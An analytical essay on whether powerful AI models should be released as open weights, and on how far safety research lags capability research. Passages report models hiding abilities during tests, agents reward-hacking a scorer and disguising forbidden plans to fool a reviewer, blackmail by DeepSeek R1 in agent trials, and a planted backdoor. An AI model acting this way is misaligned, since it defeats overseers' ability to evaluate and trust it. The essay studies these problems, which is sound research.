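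The commentary argues for allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is reasonably strong evidence for doing so and no less burdensome measure would work. It points out that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients for weapons. It would accept requiring developers to have frontier models independently tested before release and to share the findings with government institutes.

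The factual part of this argument is out of date. In August 2025 the commentary could still claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Waiting for confident evidence is also riskier with open weights, because that evidence may come from an attack using a model nobody can recall. But the commentary is right that precaution needs a stopping point, because the rule amounts to a ban if developers can't find out what evidence would be enough to permit release.

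Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, holds a more mixed view. He starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source because of its long record in software and its value for studying how models work inside. He thinks that people worry too much about terrorists and that rogue copies of open models wouldn't gain much power by spreading across the internet. He worries more about AI systems seizing power from inside influential institutions, where the models would often be closed.

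His main fear about open weights is that attack will outpace defence in the long run. People may be able to protect buildings and networks, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. A country such as North Korea might become able to kill billions of people.

Ngo would like open models to stay a year or two behind closed ones so that the world has time to prepare, and he thought they did when he wrote. If they caught up, he would require developers to give defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights. He wants the period fixed because an open-ended review could get stuck in bureaucracy or be swayed by special interests. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the current lag at 3 to 12 months, so open models are close to catching up. Moonshot's twelve days and Z.ai's two weeks are short, voluntary versions of what he proposed.

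### Whether tests can find the threshold

Deciding release model by model requires the ability to tell which models are dangerous. Carlsmith calls this ability risk evaluation, and improving it is a kind of safety research. If safety research is falling behind capability research, risk evaluation is probably falling behind too. A case-by-case policy then becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

Anthropic had full access to Opus 4 and still couldn't determine whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, so it added them as "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic could do that because Opus 4 was closed. The only provisional option for a developer about to publish weights is to wait.

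Tests can also miss dangers. Tse and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that ordinary tests show only a minimum of what a model can do, since further training may bring out more. OpenAI reported that even maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below its "high" threshold for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt still thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that, in retrospect, the model would have met the threshold for biological and similar weapons. One of his readers described a worse case, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities during testing and the developer publishes it. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may notice that a published model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

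Because nobody can recall published weights, wrongly passing a dangerous model is a permanent mistake, and even a good test will make it eventually. Suppose, in invented figures, that tests catch 90% of dangerous models and that ten dangerous models come up for release. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Under a rule that counts only marginal risk, a dangerous model becomes part of the baseline once it is released. The next developer with an equally dangerous model can then accurately say that releasing it would add very little risk.

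## How large the gap between capability and safety research is

How much release policy can achieve depends on how far safety research lags behind capability research, but nobody has measured that gap directly. The available figures describe effort, results or adequacy. Effort is what people put into safety research, such as papers, working hours, money and computing power. Results are what safety methods achieve when tested on a model. Adequacy is whether those results are good enough for the systems developers now run. The research gap is a matter of adequacy, but most published figures measure effort because papers and people are easier to count.

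### Papers

A count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into four classes. One was AI safety. The others were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class, most of them recent:

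| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The largest subject is interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its answers, with 657 papers. Alignment training follows with 457. Another 298 papers are about making models withstand inputs designed to trick them, and 286 are about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Conference papers on some of the problems closest to loss of control are much rarer, with 34 on scheming and deception and nine on control methods.

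These numbers are small partly because the count leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Titles and abstracts are also weak evidence of what a paper contributes, and the line between safety and ordinary reliability is blurred. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Mainstream researchers may have taken up the subject, or some may have learned to describe their usual work as safety, but the count isn't enough to separate these explanations.

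*Still a drop in the bucket*, an older report from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimated that about 2% of AI research was on safety, or about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in that time, but their share stayed small because the rest of the field was growing too.

The two figures use different definitions of safety and cover different sets of papers, so they don't show that safety's share has quadrupled. ETO deliberately defines safety broadly, as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in the real world. This includes explainability and bias, which the conference count mostly puts in other classes. Georgetown's analysts labelled a sample of articles by this definition, then trained a classifier to apply it to a collection of English-language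 AI research far larger than the output of three conferences. By the conference count's narrower definition, safety made up just under 1% of papers from 2019 to 2023, about half of Georgetown's share for nearly the same years. Most of the rise to 8.3% came after Georgetown's data ended.

The rest of the field is still growing faster in absolute terms. Between 2024 and 2025, the conferences added 374 safety papers and nearly 3,000 others, or about eight for every safety paper. The other papers include work on fairness and reliability, so not all of them were capability research.

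### What companies publish and what they keep back

Counts of academic papers are also a poor measure of research at the companies that build the strongest models. In ETO's ranking of companies by safety articles from 2019 to 2024, Microsoft has 326 and IBM has 241. The engineering company Robert Bosch is in the top ten with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke used the companies' own websites to estimate safety's share of their research. Finke had a Gemini model judge from titles how likely each of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers was to be about safety. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic, the company best known for caring about safety.

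Readers soon pointed out that Finke had collected posts from Anthropic's main research page and missed many on its separate Alignment Science Blog, so the decline may be partly an artefact. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

One reader raised the more basic objection that what matters is how much of the work on the most advanced language models is about safety, which outsiders can't see because companies publish little of that work. Finke had expected successful results to come out after about six months. The reply was that the companies rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work.

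This makes any count of publications overstate safety's share of research. Suppose a company completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects. If it publishes everything, safety is 10% of its output. If it publishes all the safety work and only 10 of the capability projects, outsiders see an even split. A company that publishes its safety findings and withholds the rest, as Bostrom recommended, therefore appears to focus more on safety than it does. The conference figures have the same weakness, since safety's share rises whenever a company stops submitting capability papers. But missing capability papers can't explain most of the increase, because the number of safety papers rose from nine to 999.

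Companies have also become more secretive about the models they release. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, examined 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI adds that developers of the leading models rarely report results on responsible AI tests.

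The 95 models were hand-picked, so the exact proportions matter less than the trend. Because of that trend, outsiders have to estimate the speed of capability research mostly from what finished models can do.

### Staff, money and computing power

Nobody publishes a complete headcount of safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. The analysis estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

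These numbers are probably too low. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each new edition had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true current total might therefore be 50 to 100% higher. That would still be only 900 to 1,200 technical safety researchers worldwide.

The number of people working full time at safety organisations has been growing by about 21% a year. One reader, using a separate dataset, estimated that the number of capability staff is growing by 30 to 40% a year. If both figures are right, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers is falling by 7 to 14% a year. Safety's share of conference papers, however, is rising. The two trends can both be real, because many people who write safety papers don't work full time at a safety organisation. Whether safety seems to be catching up therefore depends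 on whether one counts papers or staff.

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research of every kind accounted for 12% of open positions at Anthropic in March and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs accounted for 31% and 28%. It did not separate safety research from other research, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so the postings don't settle how large the gap is. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column from the same month, compared investment in safety jobs to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. The column relied on what Olson called a rough estimate.

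Public figures on spending are even scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Frontier Model Forum*. That is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one leading system. But the fund is a poor measure of what the companies spend on safety, because they do most of that work in-house and don't publish its budget.

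The most useful figure would be how much of its computing power a company gives to safety research, because Gan's estimate of whether a slowdown can work depends on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had total computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than 1 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes newer estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research and for running their models, but none of these estimates show how much goes to safety research.

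Outsiders can't measure the gap from the largest training runs either. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax each spent on computing power for research and development. Much of the rest pays for experiments. Some of those may be safety experiments, but outsiders can't tell how many.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they divide their computing power among research activities. Companies would first need a system for classifying its use. Some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, serves both capability and safety, and a company could make the share it devotes to safety look much larger by classifying such work as safety research.

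### How fast capability is growing

Capability is easier to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete by itself half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take on the tasks, which are mainly in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The length had doubled about every three months since 2024.

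METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Other estimates in 2026 put the doubling time closer to four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are no longer hard enough for the strongest models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. GPT-4 scored about 126, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has also grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

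Safety has no equivalent index, so nobody can calculate the research gap by subtracting one index from the other. A rising share of safety papers doesn't show that the gap is shrinking, because it compares the amounts of work, not what the work achieves. If safety research used to advance by one unit a year and now advances by two, its speed has doubled, but the gap still grows if capability advances by three.

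Much of the growth in capability also comes from larger computers and unpublished engineering, so comparing capability papers with safety papers leaves out a large part of what safety research has to keep up with.

The same reasoning prevents a confident conclusion in the other direction. Safety research doesn't need as many people or papers as capability research to keep up, because a single good method might work on every developer's models for years. The small numbers are some evidence that society is investing little in safety, but they don't measure how much that investment achieves.

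### What safety tests measure

Successive models often score better on the same safety tests, but the improvement may have little to do with safety research, so it is an unreliable measure of what that research achieves. For example, a model trained on more data with more computing power will probably do better on a test that counts false answers because it knows more facts, even if nobody has worked on honesty.

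Safetywashing means presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of chat models on a range of common safety tests and measured how closely their safety scores correlated with their general ability and the computing power used to train them. The correlation was high for many of the tests. On those tests, a developer can report a safer model simply by making a more capable one.

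Some of these gains benefit users, because the model makes fewer mistakes. But capability research produced them, so they don't show that safety research is catching up. They also give little reassurance about dangers that grow with capability, because a model can get better at recognising harmful requests while becoming far more useful to somebody who gets past its refusals.

A low correlation doesn't make a test good, because the test may measure a separate safety property or it may measure very little. The finding is also from 2024, so it doesn't show how many of today's tests have the same fault. Its most useful lesson is that researchers should apply a safety technique to one model and leave that model's general ability roughly unchanged to show that the technique works.

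Even if a valid test showed that a model had improved, somebody would still have to judge whether it had improved enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes such a judgement. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine developers on evidence from before 3 June 2026. One of the six subjects was existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems, and its technical safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The other six developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, failed. Panel members called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that detecting a dangerous tendency in a model doesn't prevent it.

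The grades are opinions from an organisation that exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology. They also concern companies' conduct more than the state of the science, so a company could get an F by ignoring methods that work. Still, the three best-graded companies also have some of the largest safety teams, and the panel did not think that even they had an adequate answer. All three keep their strongest models closed, but that doesn't show that closure makes a company more careful, since they are also among the richest in the group and can afford more safety research.

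### AI systems as safety researchers

If safety research is short of people, AI systems might do the work. Anthropic tried this with nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. It gave each copy a place to run experiments, a shared forum for findings and a server that scored its ideas. Their task was to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, which is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

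The score was the share of a performance gap that the method recovered. At 0%, the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and at 100% it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The OECD incident monitor entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents reached 97%, far ahead of human researchers. They also found ways to cheat the scoring, known as reward hacking.

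A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August 2026. It set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour. Some are familiar from everyday use, such as hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, sounding certain when the model doesn't know, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The others were deception, power seeking, reward hacking, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model comply with harmful requests) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is reading).

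For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent had about half an hour on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, to train a small open-weight model. It shared the score with the others and started again. The agents could not train the small model to imitate Claude or any other larger model.

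The main measure was the share of the safety gap that a method closed on each test:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a method raises a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100, it has closed 45 of the 60 points to a perfect score, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a method that fails to improve one of the tests gets zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Because each method started from a fixed model and had only half an hour of training, the gains are unlikely to be safetywashing.

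Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in Petri too, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

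For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which is partly luck because the scores are noisy. On deception, the agents' best attempt closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at 20%. The difference in cost was larger, with an agent using about $4 an hour of Claude's time, compared with $150 an hour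 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though this doesn't include the chips.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what a company would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to train, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap using some 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. The comparison favors Sonnet because it was working directly to improve its score on Petri, the same test the researchers used to judge the result, while Anthropic's ordinary training has to deal with many problems besides these ten. Even so, the full training left 28% of the gap open on a test of well-known failures.

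Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. The agents were easier to catch because they often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

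Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product can do safety research. It has published the code, so other researchers can repeat the experiment on open-weight models, but only Anthropic can repeat it on its unreleased version of Opus.

### Whether automation would help capability more

The study gives good evidence that AI can make safety research much cheaper when there is already a known failure and a test for it, and agents only have to raise the score. The shortage of safety research may be most serious where no such test exists. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because the people checking its work may miss its mistakes.

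Other failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so an agent studying them can no longer try hundreds of ideas at half an hour each. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Chan and colleagues are similarly concerned that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Automation could free human researchers to spend more time checking AI systems' work, but a company could use that time to make its models more capable. The remaining researchers might also understand less of what the systems were doing, or have too much to review.

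Automation could widen the gap faster even if it sped up capability and safety research equally. If it doubled the speed of each, the difference between their speeds would also double, and the developer in the earlier worked example would pass the limit of its safety methods after six months instead of a year. To keep the full year, safety research would have to speed up by a larger factor than capability research.

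Chan and colleagues found little data on whether capability research is outpacing safety research. They suggest that companies test AI systems separately on safety and capability tasks, and ask staff on different teams how much more productive AI has made them. Companies could also record how many researchers they employ and how often AI systems try to sabotage their work or mislead them. They could give commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and the public might see only industry-wide totals. A company could do all of this without publishing its weights or methods.

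## Whether openness helps safety research more than capability research

Openness, like automation, could change the relative speed of safety and capability research. Supporters of open release expect outsiders with a model's weights to speed up safety research by a larger factor than capability research. There is good evidence that both gain from open models, but no published study seems to have measured the two gains together, so any comparison has to combine separate evidence on each.

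### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology catalogued what researchers do with open models that they can't do with closed ones. They went through about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open models such as GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, and found 258 in which the researchers needed the weights. In 137 papers on closed models, the researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models and study their outputs.

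Seven other uses wholly or mostly require the weights. Interpretability research depends on examining a model's internals, and fine-tuning lets safety researchers test whether a safeguard survives further training. Closed developers offer only limited versions of both. But researchers also use weights to continue a model's original training on new data, compress it so that it takes less computing power to run, combine it with other models, modify it in other ways, and measure how well it runs on particular chips. Much of this is capability research or ordinary engineering. The count shows that weights are a general research tool, but not how much of the work was about safety, because Miller and colleagues sorted the papers by what researchers did to the model, whatever their purpose.

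Some techniques help both safety and capability research. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* lists research that used open models, including work on watermarking AI-written text and preventing models from revealing private information. It also lists a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory, which is equally useful for testing safeguards and for building a better coding assistant.

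Open models also make experiments easier to repeat, because developers retire old versions of closed models and nobody can then check earlier results on them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that the conclusions of many experiments depend on facts about the model that are currently available only for open-weight models.

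### How much safety research uses open models

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a LessWrong post, gives the most direct count of which models safety research uses. It covers 521 AI safety papers and blog posts drawn from yearly reviews of the field for 2019 to 2025. Of the 330 papers whose models are known, 64.2% used both open-weight and closed models, 25.8% used only open-weight models, 8.2% used only closed models through an API, and 1.8% used only a company's internal models. Nine in ten therefore used an open-weight model, though many of the researchers may only have prompted it.

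To test whether safety research needs the strongest models, the author also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score 477 of the papers and posts against written criteria. By its scoring, only 13 of them, or 2.7%, could not have reached their central result without access to frontier models. Another 32.9% benefited from stronger models but also showed the main effect on weaker ones. The other 64.4% used weaker models or none at all.

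This finding weakens the case for publishing the strongest models. If safety researchers rarely need the newest model, releasing its weights adds little to what they can already do with older ones. One of Greenblatt's readers similarly complained that safety researchers mostly ignored DeepSeek's largest models.

Some areas of safety research depend on strong models more than others. None of the 43 theoretical papers and posts needed frontier models, and 86.5% of those on interpretability used weaker models or none. The share that needed frontier models was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, because weak models can do little to evade oversight. The share was also higher than average among the most cited papers, at 7.3%. The count includes only completed research, so it leaves out projects that outsiders abandoned, or never thought of, for lack of access.

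Computing power is often a bigger obstacle to studying large models than permission. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) compared the size of the models studied in 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models with the size of those developers had released. The released models were 2.7 times larger in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times larger by 2024. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, more than most university groups have to spare. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought lack of access to large models was not yet holding interpretability back, because its methods were too immature to work on them.

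Academics still rely heavily on open models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) calls them "a lifeline for academic research", including for the work of Artzi, who is at Cornell and also works for Google DeepMind. Scientists in general are using them more. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found that, among papers using a single family of language models, the open-weight share reached 44.0% in 2026. Recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while the use of Llama and Mistral fell. Research outside AI companies therefore depends increasingly on whether a few Chinese companies keep releasing open models.

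### Findings on small models, and whether they carry over

The Deep Ignorance project tested whether developers can make a model safer by never teaching it dangerous facts. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, the researchers removed material related to biological risks from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models scored close to random guessing on tests of dangerous biology but kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the removed material, they still knew much less about it than unfiltered models. By comparison, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo methods that remove knowledge from a finished model.

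*Deep Ignorance* is a strong example of outside safety research, but it gives limited support to publishing a leading model's weights. The researchers had to train their own models from scratch, so they needed open data and code more than finished weights. They were also studying how to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, a problem that open release makes much worse, since a closed developer can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer. The *Singapore Consensus* calls this resistance a key goal for open-weight models. Progress on it would make open release safer but would do less to help a company keep control of its own systems.

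In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a particular trigger set off bad behaviour. They found a steering vector, a set of numbers that suppressed the behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. In both, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) also cites a study that moved steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Each experiment cost less than $80 in computing time.

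Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that safety methods developed on small models also work on frontier systems, but their evidence doesn't establish this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is 350 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model. They also work for a company, Martian, and one of them led the backdoor study. Their result is encouraging evidence that safety methods transfer between models of moderately different sizes, as is a similar result from Chen and colleagues' automated researchers.

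There is better evidence that faults found in open models also appear in closed ones, including the strings of characters that Seger and colleagues described. In a 2025 experiment in which models acted as a company's agents, DeepSeek R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials, and leading closed models also acted against the company. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned an open model and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o to write insecure code, and both began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. Open models are therefore useful for finding faults that closed ones might share, but somebody still has to test the remedies on the strongest systems.

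### What capability research gains

Publishing weights has helped people make models more capable. After Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, outsiders developed ControlNet, which lets users specify a figure's pose or the outline of a scene. ControlNet trains a copy of part of the network to process the pose or outline and leaves the original weights unchanged. Users also shared methods for training small add-ons that teach the model a style or character, merged models by averaging their weights, and worked out how to make animations. Stable Diffusion was seldom the most advanced image generator, but these techniques made it far more useful.

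Similarly, other developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA language models into specialized models called MathCoder and WizardCoder. They reported that these models nearly matched or slightly beat GPT-4 on a test of mathematics or programming, although LLaMA itself was far behind.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, used GitHub activity to estimate how much Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 increased research. He compared about 6,400 people who had worked on papers about language models with about 4,800 who had contributed to popular projects outside AI, excluding Meta's staff. The language-model researchers' activity dropped in the week after the release, perhaps because they were trying out the new model. It then rose to between 40% and 140% above its earlier level, depending on the method and period.

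Habibi warns against treating this increase as a precise estimate of LLaMA's effect. Language-model research was already booming, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, and he couldn't observe who had used LLaMA. When he ended the analysis before GPT-4's release, the increase was smaller but still clear. He also didn't separate safety research from other work. Safety was a tiny share of machine-learning research in 2023, so most of the extra activity was probably not on safety, though safety research could still have grown by a larger percentage than other research.

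The effect of DeepSeek R1 is harder to determine. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained R1 to reason. It also used R1's answers to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that people then used both open and closed models much more, and that OpenAI and Google released open-weight models of their own. This is evidence about the market more than about research, and Google had already released its first open-weight Gemma models in 2024. OpenAI had launched a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 and kept its method private, so R1's method was probably most valuable to developers who were behind.

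The research gap depends on the strongest systems, so helping weaker developers catch up doesn't necessarily widen it. A leading company may already have privately discovered much of what outsiders publish. But it can use anything it hadn't thought of, and Bengio and colleagues report that closed developers frequently adopt techniques from open models. Openness may also reduce the money available for capability research. Artzi points out that volunteers can write free software, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity to train a model. He adds that if developers of open models rely on distillation, they partly depend on closed companies' spending.

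### A study that could compare the two

A developer that already planned to publish a new model could measure how much access to the weights helps each kind of research. It would invite safety teams and capability teams to apply for the weights six months early and choose the recipients in each group by lottery. The other teams would get the usual API access, and every team would have the same computing budget. The safety teams would try to reduce misbehaviour such as deception, and the capability teams would try to improve the model's programming or mathematics. Independent judges would score the results on tests that none of the teams had seen.

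Comparing winners with losers would show how much openness speeds up safety research (b) and capability research (a), two of the unknowns in the earlier condition, b × s > a × f. If the speed-ups were 50% and 20%, as in the earlier example, openness would slow the growth of the gap only if capability research were less than 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times as fast as safety research. Nobody knows the actual ratio of the two speeds, but the trial would show how large it could be before release did more harm than good.

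The lottery would miss effects that spread beyond the teams, such as a competitor copying the model's design. Researchers could look for such effects by repeating Habibi's analysis for several releases, after sorting the GitHub projects into safety, capability and mixed work.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

If safety research needs outsiders but publishing weights also helps capability research, developers could share something other than weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made an influential case for this in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

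Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the delay to grow as they approached AGI, because they would want to avoid provoking a public backlash or alarming competitors. Companies would also need fewer people to develop the next system, since AI would do more of the research. Eventually a few dozen people might be responsible for making the world's most powerful AI safe and finding out whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe.

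He thinks such a group would probably miss something. Many faults in an AI system are harmless enough for people to notice and correct. But a capable system with the wrong goals might try to hide them, and one such fault could be catastrophic. More people taking different approaches would have a better chance of finding it.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder and the least careful one might win. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to use spies to find out what American companies are doing. During the Second World War, Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, than Congress did. On this view, secrecy keeps information from the public and from scientists who could help, but not from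 rivals.

He wants companies to announce what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they aren't endangering anyone. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored API access to every model they use internally. He estimates this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and studying alignment. He doesn't want companies to publish the weights, because terrorists could then use them.

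One objection to disclosure is that it speeds up rivals. Rivals who learn that a capability exists know that it's possible and worth the money, even if nobody explains how to build it. Giving thousands of people access would also create more opportunities for distillation. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and governments exaggerate the harm, since an argument about why a system is safe does little to help anyone build one. He says he isn't confident about any of this.

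His plan would probably help safety research more than capability research, because it opens the models to inspection without publishing the training methods. But the gain might be much smaller than he estimates. Far fewer than 10,000 people work full-time on technical safety research, so most of those given access would have to come from other fields. An ordinary API would also limit them mainly to prompting, which would let them test how a model behaves, but interpretability researchers would need deeper access.

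### Total research transparency and the AI 2040 proposals

The AI Futures Project later went much further. *AI 2040*, its scenario for how the world might handle superintelligence, includes a policy called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI and slow it down. Each would have to know that the other was keeping its promises, so the project worked out four ways of sharing information:

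| Proposal | What the public sees | What stays secured | Main cost | New algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all algorithms, code and experiments | Weights, some training data, customer data | Companies lose their trade secrets, and secret projects can copy the methods | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved and partly censored | The research, which only staff and auditors see | A small group has to judge whether the systems are safe | About 47% |
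| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | Algorithms as well as weights | Researchers and auditors can't leave the site or communicate with the outside | About 14% |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | No new research to see | Nothing new to secure | Nobody develops stronger models | None |

The AI Futures Project calls its percentages very rough guesses. It recommends total research transparency for Plan A. The ban is part of a separate plan for halting AI development.

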